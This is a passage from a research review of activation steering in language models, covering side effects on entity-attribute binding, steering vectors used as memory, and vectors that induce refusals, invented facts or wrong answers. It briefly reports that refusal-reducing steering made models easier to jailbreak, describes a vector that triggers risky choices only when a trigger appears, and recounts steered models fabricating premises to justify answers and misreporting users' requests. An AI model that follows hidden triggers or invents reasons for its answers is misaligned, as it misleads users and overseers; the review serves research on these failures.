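Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control was small, with six combinations of vector and behaviour and one random seed. It also measured the judged behaviours rather than recall, so it does not show that random vectors leave recall intact.

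Most of the variation in the matrix of side effects, about 64%, follows a single pattern that runs from elaborate to terse answers. This matters when testing a concision vector for binding errors, because a terse answer mentions fewer facts and so has fewer chances to get one wrong. The total number of errors could therefore hide an increase in the error rate per fact.

For context faithfulness, one of the 67 behaviours, the judge scores whether an answer uses only the information in a supplied text. A fabrication should lower this score. A swap error might not, because the wrong attribute still comes from the text, as France does in the passage about Alice and Bob. The sample prompt for this group describes only tardigrades, so there is no second entity to confuse them with. None of the 67 scores measures whether an attribute goes to the right entity, so the matrix can't show how often steering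 causes binding errors.

The study gives reason to doubt that a steering vector is safe just because its cosine similarity to the binding directions, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way, is close to zero. For the behaviours in the study, similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not usefully predict its effect on refusal.

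Part of the reason is that a symmetric measure such as similarity can't correctly predict the side effects in both directions when they have opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

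The researchers did better by estimating what a vector turns into as it passes through the layers. They fitted a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer, using only unsteered text, and trained a linear probe r_j for each behaviour j. The forecast effect of vector v_i on that behaviour is

forecast = (W v_i)·r_j

For the 10% of pairs with the largest forecasts, the forecast had the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts were worse at predicting the size of an effect. Knowing only which behaviours tend to react to steering was a more accurate way to identify the largest effects.

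Forecasting binding errors this way would be harder. The formula describes a shift along one direction, such as more or less empathy, but a swap depends on how the activations at several tokens relate to each other. A probe for France or for Bob alone does not capture that relation. The method might still predict how a vector shifts the query at the last token, but nobody appears to have tried this.

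### Losing the question and following the wrong fact

Strong steering can greatly lower scores on broader measures of quality, such as relevance and coherence. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits and impressions of public figures. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received the same personas as written instructions. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 for the instructed models.

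These averages cover all trials and may include very strong steering, so they probably overstate the damage at a sensible strength. Bas and Novak found that the intended trait was most visible at low to moderate strengths, while relevance and coherence fell steadily as strength increased. Relevance and coherence scores would not reliably detect a swap, since "Bob lives in France" is fluent and on topic even when it is wrong.

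Goyal and Daumé looked for narrower damage. They distinguished general abilities, such as fluency and exam performance, from abilities close to the one being steered, and tested these related abilities under both ordinary and misleading conditions. In one set of experiments, they tried to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. If the text names Duke as the 1994 college basketball champion, the steered model should answer "Duke", although Arkansas actually won.

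The misleading condition used a text about something similar. The question still asked for the 1994 champion, but the text said that Kentucky won in 1996. The correct response is to ignore the text and answer from memory. The researchers tried five steering methods on four models:

| Model | Accuracy without a text, unsteered | Accuracy with a misleading text, unsteered | Accuracy with a misleading text, steered |
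|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Llama 3B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

When the prompt included no text, steering changed accuracy by at most 0.07, so it had not erased the answers the models had learned. Their wrong answer was probably "Kentucky", which would assign another year's winner to the 1994 championship and closely resemble a swap error, but the paper does not break down the mistakes.

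The intervention added the vectors at just one of the last five tokens, after the model had processed the text, so the stored record of the text was intact. The damage must therefore have come from the lookup, where a changed query would act, or from what the model did afterwards.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the model relied too much on the text. The vectors are designed to make models rely on the text over their memory, and a model that does this too strongly will name the only champion the text mentions. It may have detected that the year was wrong and still answered "Kentucky". A text that gave the champions of both 1994 and 1996 would separate the two explanations, because relying on the text would favour neither answer, and the model could choose correctly only by using the binding of winners to years.

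Goyal and Daumé found a similar contrast when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they became easier to trick with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In Llama 8B, the share of safe responses to such prompts fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. Binding could likewise seem intact after steering if it were tested only on short, easy passages.

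## Stored facts replayed as steering vectors

The vectors in the previous experiments carried a behaviour or a topic. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, made vectors from a user's statements, such as "My dog's name is Pepper", and added them in a later conversation that no longer contained the statement. The models often repeated the word "Pepper" but could rarely use it as the name of a dog. This shows that an averaged vector can carry little of a binding, though the tests don't count swap errors because each involves only one stored fact.

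Earlier work had used steering vectors as a memory for skills. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) took the difference between an AI agent's activations in good and bad attempts at past tasks, and added it to the agent's activations on similar tasks. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the average score on four agent benchmarks from 30.63 to 36.32. Written instructions raised it to 37.90, and both together raised it to 41.89. Zhao and colleagues left facts to text retrieval, which they considered good enough. Jumle tested whether activations could hold facts too.

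### How the memory works

Jumle runs the model twice on an ordinary follow-up message, such as "I want to discover some new music". In one run the message comes after the user's statement, and in the other after a reference text or nothing at all. The stored vector, called a shift, is the weighted average difference between the two runs over the tokens of the follow-up:

Δ = Σ w_t · [h_t(with the statement) − h_t(with the reference)]

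The weights w_t sum to one and are larger where the model is less certain about the next token. For facts, the reference run contains only the follow-up, so the shift includes everything the statement changed.

Each shift has a key, which describes the kind of conversation it belongs to:

k = normalise(average over t of Wᵀ(h_t − μ))

Here μ is the average activation on 100 generic prompts. The matrix W rescales the 256 directions along which those activations vary most. Without this rescaling, the features that all texts share would make unrelated conversations look alike. The key comes from the run without the statement, so it represents talk about music, for example, rather than the user's opinion of jazz.

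A matrix M stores the link from keys to shifts. To add an entry, Jumle updates it as follows:

M_new = M + (Δ − Mk)kᵀ

Since k has length one, M_new·k = Mk + (Δ − Mk) = Δ, so the key retrieves exactly its own shift. In a later conversation, the same calculation on the user's text gives a new key q, and the model's activations become

h' = h + α·g·Mq

The gate g is 1 if the cosine similarity between q and at least one stored key exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. When g is 1, the method injects the vector at every token in three of the last layers.

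The gate worked well. About 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts were identical to the replies without a memory, compared with 6% to 10% when Jumle forced the gate open. The failures below therefore happened in conversations where the memory was supposed to affect the replies.

In this design, the link between the dog and its name is stored mostly outside the model, in the matrix that connects a kind of conversation to a shift. If a user talked about a dog and a cat together, both gates might open, and both shifts would enter at the same tokens with nothing to indicate which name belongs to which animal. Jumle gave every statement its own memory and tested them one at a time, so nobody knows how often the model would mix up the names.

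### Why an average should lose the pairing

When the statement is in the prompt, attention works out its effect anew at each token. A question about the dog's name draws heavily on "Pepper", and a question about dinner hardly at all. One can write the effect at token t as

effect_t = c + d_t

where c is the average effect and d_t is how far token t departs from it. Averaging removes the d_t terms and leaves c, which the memory then adds everywhere. Jumle argues that a fact consists almost entirely of d_t, because it matters only at one place in one kind of answer.

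Suppose the statement pushes the model towards "Pepper" at one token in ten and does nothing at the other nine. The averaged vector then pushes one tenth as hard at every token. At strength 1, the push is too weak at the token where "Pepper" belongs. Strength 10 restores the full push there but also applies it at the other nine tokens, where the model should be writing something else.

A separate patching experiment on seven facts, in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B, supports the first step of the argument. Two prompts differed only in whether the dog was called Pepper or Rocky. Copying the activations at "Pepper" into the Rocky prompt switched the answer completely, up to the late layers, while copying those at "dog" in the question had no effect in any layer. The model therefore reads the name from where the user gave it, which agrees with the evidence in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*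 that models return to the passage for each answer.

The token "dog" may still play a part in the binding despite its null result. Only the name differs between the two prompts, so a tag or pointer at "dog" would be the same in both, and copying it could not change the answer. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that an entity's token before the attribute can still contain an address for it. Even if an address survived the averaging, it would be useless in Jumle's later conversation, because the sentence it refers to is gone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' pointer to "cod" failed for the same reason in a passage that didn't contain "cod".

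### What happened to the facts

Jumle tested Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B on 41 statements: 12 facts (names of relatives and pets, a job, a home town), 15 broad leanings such as being vegetarian, 8 dislikes, and 6 single preferences such as a favourite sport. Three follow-up messages per statement produced the shifts. Before running the main study, Jumle registered six claims and the rules for deciding whether each one held.

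The main measure for facts is clean use, meaning a coherent reply that uses the right value as a fact about the user. The prompts are requests that require the fact but don't ask for it, such as one for a short birthday message to the user's sister. With the statement in the prompt, clean use was 96% in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. With the memory instead, it peaked at 15% and 12%, respectively, at strength 1.

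At greater steering strengths, the models mentioned the fact more often but did not use it more. At strength 2, 89% of one model's replies and 86% of the other's mentioned the fact without using it cleanly. Most of these replies were loops, and the loop rate was 82% in both models. When asked for the dog's name, the larger model replied with "I" and then "Pepper" over and over. At lower strengths, the models usually answered that they did not know.

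The yes/no questions come closer to testing binding. The user asks either "Is my dog called Pepper?" or "Is my dog called Max?", and a model that has linked the dog to Pepper should become more confident in the correct answer to both. Without the memory, the models always said no, which gives 50% accuracy. With the statement in the prompt, they got 94% right. The memory did not improve accuracy at any strength. At strength 2, the larger model's margin in favour of the correct answer rose by 0.78 when the answer was yes and fell by 0.73 when it was no, so the vector pushed the model towards "yes" almost equally whichever name the question contained.

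Jumle passed the shifts directly through the model's output layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see what they contained. Halfway through the network, the name ranked around 70,000th in a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. It entered the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the layers. The logit lens is unreliable in earlier layers, but the result is consistent with the model's behaviour. The shift seems to encode a word to output, with no information about whose name it is.

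Besides averaging, the choice of layers may also be a cause. The memory acts at layers 20, 21 and 23 of 24 in the smaller model. If this model retrieves attributes in its middle layers, as the models in the binding experiments do, the vector arrives too late to affect the lookup, whatever it contains. However, in a preliminary sweep over layers 4 to 23, Jumle found fact-specific effects only in the last five layers, which makes it less likely that an earlier layer would have worked. That sweep used only some of the statements and was not part of the registered study.

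One control could have revealed swap errors because it put another statement's shift behind the gate. For instance, the shift for the cat's name might be applied in a conversation about the dog. Jumle reports that this control never made the model give the correct name, but does not report how often the model called the dog by the other animal's name.

### How a dislike turns into a like

The steering vectors preserved preferences better than facts, but they reversed some preferences. After storing "I can't stand jazz music", Jumle asked the larger model for something to listen to while cooking. With one version of the memory, the model recommended jazz classics by Miles Davis, Bill Evans and Chet Baker.

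The versions differ only in the reference state that Jumle subtracted. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let j stand for the concept of jazz and s for the dislike, and suppose the activations are roughly sums:

"I can't stand jazz" ≈ j + s

"I'm a huge jazz fan" ≈ j − s

average of "I can't stand rock", "I can't stand pop" and so on ≈ m + s

Subtracting the opposite statement gives 2s, which is only the dislike. Subtracting the average of the alternatives cancels the dislike and leaves jazz as j − m, where m is the average of the other kinds of music. Subtracting nothing leaves j + s, and the result depends on which part is stronger. Jumle expected the jazz part to be stronger because earlier work had found that language models represent negation weakly.

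The measurements agree. The first two columns of numbers show how the memory changed the judge's score for the replies at strength 1. A positive value means the replies avoided what the user dislikes. The last two columns show how much the stored shift itself favours words on the liked side over those on the disliked side at the last layer.

| Subtracted when storing the dislike | Replies, 2B | Replies, 9B | Words, 2B | Words, 9B |
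|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite statement | +0.23 | +0.25 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| Average of eight alternatives | −0.38 | −0.37 | −10.6 | −11.6 |
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 | −3.2 | −3.6 |

With the average of the alternatives subtracted, the memory pushed replies the wrong way for every dislike in both models. With nothing subtracted, it did so for five of seven dislikes in the smaller model and seven of eight in the larger one. For leanings stated positively, the memory pushed replies the right way with all three references, because the concept and the attitude agree in those cases.

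This resembles the failure with Pepper, since the vector kept the word but lost what the sentence said about it. It is not a swap error, because there is only one user and one kind of music. The standard difference-of-means recipe can also lose the relation that a vector is supposed to carry if both sets of prompts share it.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found a similar loss in vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring". The vectors reflected how closely two concepts are related, but not which of them includes the other. However, a probe could read a similar one-way relation (whether an object is an instance of a concept) from the models' activations. Gangloff recovered part of this instance relation by reading the activations at the token that names the object and subtracting the average for objects that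 are not instances of the concept.

### Failed claims and disagreeing judges

Two of the six registered claims failed in at least one model. The claim about leanings failed in both models. It required the memory to improve replies at both strength 1 and strength 2, and to beat every control clearly. At strength 1, the memory moved the judge's score in the right direction by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the statement was in the prompt. At strength 2, the judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent, and the gain was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

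Jumle's other failed prediction was that the memory would leave yes/no accuracy on facts unchanged. In the smaller model at strength 2, accuracy fell by 0.15. This contradicts the claim as worded, but it barely weakens the view that the vector cannot serve as a fact to reason from.

The original judge was Qwen3.5-9B, so the model graded its own replies. After the registered analysis, Jumle had four more models, three of them from other families, label all 34,200 replies. The table shows whether each claim held under each judge.

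| Judge | Leanings transfer | Facts are rarely used cleanly | The reference reverses dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (original) | no | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-20B | no | yes | yes |
| Gemma-4-12B | no | yes | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | no | no |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2B only | yes | no |
| Majority of the three other families | yes | yes | yes |

Llama's disagreement on facts deserves little weight. A reply must contain the name to use it, but the name was missing from 48% of the replies that Llama labelled as using the fact, compared with 1% for each of the other new judges. Jumle excluded Llama for this reason. The larger Qwen judge's results matched the direction of every effect on dislikes, but one of its intervals touched zero.

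The result for leanings is harder to interpret. The majority vote of three judges, one of which is Llama, supports the claim, although none of the three judges' labels do so alone. The original judge was the strictest about coherence, accepting 62% of the replies about preferences, while the other judges Jumle trusted accepted 72% to 76%. How far leanings transfer therefore depends partly on how garbled a reply can be and still count. Jumle planned a human check of the judge's labels but did not carry it out, so no human has confirmed any of these figures. The gap between 15% and 96% on facts is too wide for the missing check to matter much, but the dislike result is less secure because it rests on seven or eight statements.

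### Adding the attribute at the entity's own token

An older method places the vector much more precisely. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, add an attribute such as "plays the oboe" at the token of the person's name, in a single layer. Their method, called REMEDI, replaces the activation at the name with

z = h_entity + W·h_attribute + b

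Here h_attribute is the model's average activation over the words that describe the attribute. The matrix W and the vector b come from training on 5,000 examples. Training rewards completions that fit the attribute, such as "the concert hall" after "John went to work at". It also penalises changes to the model's predictions at the tokens between the name and the answer. This penalty discourages vectors that make the model output the target word everywhere, a safeguard that Jumle's shifts lacked.

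In one experiment, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had to rank a person's true occupation first among 28. When the prompt included a sentence from the person's biography, the edit raised accuracy from 55% to 71%. Without that sentence, the edit raised accuracy from 5% to 66% in GPT-J and from 4% to 64% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

So the models could often use an attribute that reached them only as a vector at the name. The comparison with Jumle's 15% isn't controlled, because REMEDI has trained parameters, acts in a middle layer for this task, and was tested on an easier task than writing a coherent free reply. Any of these differences, or the placement, could explain part of the gap.

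Hernandez and colleagues used REMEDI to overwrite facts the model had learned in training about famous entities. The edited model preferred the new fact over the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the prompt simply stated the new fact. But the edits often damaged the rest of the model's description of the entity. Descriptions scored 24.8 for similarity to the model's earlier ones after REMEDI edits, compared with 40.5 when the prompt stated the fact. After an edit that made opera Leonhard Euler's field, the model described him as a composer born in Venice. After an edit that made Japan the origin of Wiener schnitzel, it described the dish as an anime series. Asked for one footballer's greatest strength, it repeated "quarterback" without end, so looping can also happen when a vector is applied at only one token.

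In these edits, the added vector was often much longer than the entity's activation. Normalisation would then shrink the rest of the token's activation, which may be why the entity lost so much of its identity. For the little-known people in the biographies, the added vector was much shorter than the activation.

### Whether one token is enough to preserve binding

REMEDI left facts about similar entities untouched in 100% of tests, but this is weak evidence about binding. Those tests used separate prompts about other entities, where presumably no edit was applied, and stating the new fact in the edited entity's prompt also scored 100%. The experiments described here edit one entity per prompt, and none tests whether Bob keeps his own job after an edit gives Alice a new one in the same passage.

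Two other studies show that a fixed vector at one entity can support different answers to different questions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a vector on sentences about the distance and direction from "City 12345" to other cities. They added it only at the codename, and Gemma 3 12B could then identify the city and answer other factual questions about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, replaced a famous name in a question with "X" and activated a single neuron at that token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer was among the five most probable tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron belonging to someone else. (They counted only questions the model could answer with the real name.)

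In both studies the vector supplies an identity, and the model's weights supply the facts. This is much easier than storing a new fact, but it limits Jumle's argument, because a fixed vector can have different effects if later layers combine it with the question. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that was always added at the last token but made the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. The effect disappeared when they restored the unsteered queries at that token, so it seems to have depended on what attention retrieved. The loss of question-dependent content therefore comes from how Jumle made and placed the vectors, not from steering in general.

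Bogdan and Lindsey's *Slot Machines* (2026) provides the best evidence about where a vector would have to be added when a passage describes several entities. They gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and found that Bob's tokens also encode Alice's trait, in directions almost unrelated to those for Bob's own trait. The model does not seem to use this second copy when it answers direct questions. Patching the characters' own tokens changed which name the model gave for the tall character, while patching the tokens of the characters after them had no effect.

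To make Alice tall, a vector for "tall" should therefore be added at Alice's own tokens. But the choice of token alone does not determine which character the attribute belongs to. When Bogdan and Lindsey steered at "cool" in Bob's sentence, along the direction for "the previous character is uncool", the model became more likely to report that neighbouring characters had opposite traits. An ordinary steering vector at Bob's tokens could thus change what the model infers about Alice if it overlapped with such directions.

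In informal trials with stronger steering at the same token, the model output "unknown" for Bob's trait. The vector was meant to change only Alice's record, but it erased Bob's attribute without replacing it with hers.

Two entities sometimes share a token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", for example, a model has to link "food" to both people. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on such sentences, though most of the models tested were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, so newer models may keep two usable bindings at one token. If so, a vector added at "food" would affect both bindings.

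## Steering that makes a model invent facts and reasons

Jumle's vectors and those of Hernandez and colleagues carried a particular fact. A vector that carries no fact can also lead to false answers, by changing whether the model answers at all, whether it relies on the passage or on its memory, or which conclusion its written reasoning has to support. Most of these errors don't require damage to the model's record of the passage, but some would look exactly like a swap error.

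### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for activations that show whether a model can recall facts about a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the residual stream at one token, each d is a fixed direction, and b is a constant. The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are the latents, or features. Training pushes almost all of them to zero at each token, so the few that are active often have a recognisable meaning. Raising one latent by α adds α times its direction to the stream, which is ordinary activation steering.

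Ferrando and colleagues first had Gemma 2 2B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" for thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names. They kept the two latents that best separated the groups across all four kinds of entity, one active on known names and one on unknown names. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", but misspelling the name as "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity latent instead.

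The model's developers had trained its chat version to decline some questions it cannot answer. When steered with the unknown-entity direction, the chat version declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born, although it correctly answered Akron, Ohio, without steering.

Making the model invent facts was harder. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. When it did work, the model made up an answer. For example, Gemma without steering replied that it had no access to the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with steering it described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Removing the unknown-entity direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream reduced refusals much more. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals, not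 false answers, but a model that answers questions about people it cannot recall is presumably inventing most of what it says.

These attributes come from the weights, so the experiments don't test binding in context. But the steering does affect a step that binding also needs. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads at the last token attend to the entity and extract its attributes. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name lowered this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction raised it. The reduction was larger than with random latents in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and in all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. A vector that weakens this attention might cause a milder version of the failure that Gur-Arieh and colleagues produced by blocking it, though nobody seems to have tested this on attributes stated in a passage.

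The vectors that changed refusals were also about twice as long as the residual stream. By the normalisation calculation given earlier, a perpendicular vector of that length shrinks everything else at the steered token to about 45% of its former size. Stronger steering can also change the entity's name. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not know. At strengths of 200 and 300 it declined to answer, and between 800 and 1,100 it called him "Leo Barnhart". A test scoring only the attribute would miss that error.

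### Whether the model itself uses these features

Steering with a latent shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to that direction. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the model relies on it in normal operation. They confirmed the steering effect on 400 questions about unknown entities, where steering raised the share of responses in which the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty from 33% to 79%.

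They then set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values only at the name. A value near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The published steering produces a value higher than any they observed without steering, and that value raised the share by 12 points. They also copied the latent's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced 12% of the natural difference between the two groups, an effect that was also not distinguishable from zero. The method can detect an effect, because setting a separate refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals of instructions by 29 points.

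Another of their tests compared questions that use an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") with questions that use a rare alias ("BFP4F"). Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name question to the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity latent recovered none. The residual stream at the name therefore contains information that helps the model find the right attribute, but this latent does not carry it.

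Che and Li suggest that such a large push may act through computations that the latent never triggers at its natural values. This is also a reason to expect side effects. A vector that makes a model refuse or invent facts may not act on the mechanism its label suggests, and even if it does, it may affect other mechanisms too.

### A direction between recall and invention

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) obtained a similar vector without a sparse autoencoder. They use "confabulation" for invented facts about unknown entities. Their questions cover eight subjects, from airports to law, with both real and made-up names in each. They recorded Llama 3 8B's activations at the last token of each question, reduced them to a few components that each involve only some of the coordinates, and took the difference between the averages for real and made-up names. The resulting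 vector changes fewer coordinates than a plain difference of means.

In one example, the model was asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist. Without steering, it listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. When steered towards recall, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. When steered towards confabulation, it gave a different list, beginning with a gradual loss of motor function. The model invented signs even without steering, so in this case the confabulation vector only changed which signs it invented.

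A vector made only from questions about celebrities also made the model invent less about the other subjects. The model mostly kept its answers about real entities at moderate strengths and lost them only at extreme ones. Steering in the opposite direction made the model invent more as strength increased, but then invention declined, possibly because the text was becoming incoherent. Vectors that changed fewer coordinates produced less incoherent text for the same reduction in invention.

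The direction reflects more than whether the model knows the name. The signal seems to arise when the answer depends on stored knowledge about the entity. A classifier trained on requests for celebrities' biographies could tell real names from made-up ones in questions about other subjects with 94.2% accuracy. When the training questions asked for the last letter of the same celebrities' names, accuracy was 50.3%, which is chance.

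Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Ardoin and colleagues included passages in their tests, so we can only guess what such a vector does when the answer is in the prompt. The model doesn't know Bob from Thailand, just as it doesn't know Wilson Brown. If it is steered strongly towards "I only answer about people I know", it might reply that it has no information about Bob, even though the passage states where he lives and the model's binding of Bob to Thailand is intact.

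### Choosing between the passage and memory

If a passage contradicts a fact from training, the model has to choose a source. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, made a vector that shifts this choice. Each of their examples concerns a fact such as the continent on which Elkhorn Ridge lies, which is Antarctica. One version of the context states that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas. The other mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is again a difference of means:

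v = (mean activation with the irrelevant sentence) − (mean activation with the relevant sentence)

Farahani and colleagues computed the steering vector v over 27 kinds of relation, separately for the tokens of the false attribute, the tokens of the entity and the last token. Adding v should make the model ignore the passage and answer "Antarctica", while subtracting it should produce "the Americas".

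Copying was easier to induce than recall, in the sense that it took a tenth of the steering strength, worked from more places and did less harm to the text:

| | Towards memory | Towards the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 30 | −3 |
| Best layer in Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 12 |
| Tokens where it worked | the false attribute only | the false attribute, the entity or the last token |
| Effect on fluency | sharp deterioration | small |
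| Highest share of target answers, Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 34% |
| Highest share of target answers, OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 15% |

The shares are for PopQA, one of the two question sets. The success rates show the opposite pattern, but they are hard to compare because they come from different prompts. The passage states the false attribute outright in the recall experiment but only mentions it in passing in the copying experiment. The prompts also included an instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which probably made copying easier to restore.

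Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, did not find the same asymmetry in larger models. Their vector is the average activation for questions without a passage minus the average for the same questions with a contradicting passage. They added it only at the last token of the prompt, where Farahani and colleagues could not restore recall. These are the results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer:

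| Model | Answers from memory, before and after steering towards memory | Answers from the passage, before and after steering towards the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Three of the four models moved further towards memory. Every model moved further towards the source it had used less before steering, so the difference might reflect how much room each model had to change. But on the second dataset, only Qwen fits that explanation. The asymmetry that Farahani and colleagues found may therefore depend on their small models, their prompts or the tokens they steered.

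Neither study reports how often steering made a model give an answer that matched neither source. Farahani and colleagues found that adding their vector at the entity or the last token made the model copy less without restoring the remembered answer, but they do not break down what it answered instead. Lou and colleagues label answers that match both sources or neither, but their comparison of models covers only answers that match exactly one. Before steering, about 17% of Llama's answers on NQ-Swap fell outside this comparison, and some of these could be fabrications.

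### What the context vector may do to binding

Farahani and colleagues' vector may affect binding more than its purpose suggests. Both versions of the context contain the words "the Americas", but only the relevant sentence ties them to Elkhorn Ridge. If the model tags attributes as the binding experiments indicate, the activations at "the Americas" should differ in their tags as well as in their relevance. The average difference could then contain a general shift from "belongs to the entity in question" to "belongs to nothing in particular", in which case adding it at the attribute would partly unbind the attribute from its entity.

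This is an inference, and a simpler explanation also fits. The sentences differ in relevance to the question, and the vector might encode only that difference. Adding the vector at the false attribute eventually lowered attention to that attribute and raised attention to the entity in the question, after which the remembered answer overtook the copied one. We would expect these results whether the attribute had lost its tag or the model had come to treat it as irrelevant, so the attention measurements do not distinguish the two explanations.

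The copying experiment bears more directly on binding. Its contexts mention the attribute, in sentences such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", but never assign it to the entity. The steered models often gave it as the answer anyway, so they did not need a record pairing the two. If a passage mentioned several entities, the same steering could make a model answer with an attribute that belongs to another entity. That would be a swap error by definition, even though the model's record of which attribute belongs to which entity was intact and its answer no longer had to match it.

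### Reasons for a wrong answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered models towards wrong answers and examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Their steering vector is the average activation on questions the model ends up answering "yes" minus the average on those it answers "no". They recorded these activations just before the model began its reasoning, and on most tasks the vector already predicted the final answer well.

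A steering vector was added at every token of the reasoning and the answer, on questions the model had answered correctly without it. For example, one model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

Cox and colleagues sort such reasoning by whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them:

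| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | sound reasoning | non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | confabulation | hallucination |

Confabulation is defined more narrowly here than in Ardoin and colleagues' study, because the false claim has to support the answer. The claim that Messi is a basketball player meets this definition. In an example of non-entailment, from a question about fruit prices, the model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

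GPT-5-mini classified the answers that steering had changed from right to wrong. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 54% as hallucination, 23.5% as confabulation and 20% as non-entailment. It labelled the remaining 2.5% as sound. These labels must be mistakes, because a wrong answer should never be labelled sound. When it classified the same 200 again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same, and it relabelled 13 of the 47 confabulations as hallucinations. The sample pools models, tasks and steering strengths, so these figures are not the rates for any particular model.

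Hallucinations generally became more common as steering strength increased, and they were most common on logical deduction questions. At large strengths, the models also failed more often to give a readable answer. Confabulation is therefore more typical of weaker steering, when the model can still construct an argument. It is harder to notice than the errors at high strengths because the text is coherent and the conclusion follows from the argument.

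General damage does not explain all the wrong answers, because random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the answer vector, changed answers less often. Their effect levelled off at around 50%, as expected from guessing. However, the answer vector was also present at the token where the model stated its answer, so it could have influenced that token directly. This might explain non-entailment without any effect on the reasoning. Confabulation is better evidence that the vector affected the reasoning, because the model changed its premises to suit the conclusion.

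The same vectors hardly worked on gpt-oss-20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports that reasoning models with edited activations misreport what the user asked for and attribute the mismatch to the user's error.

### Errors that look like lost binding

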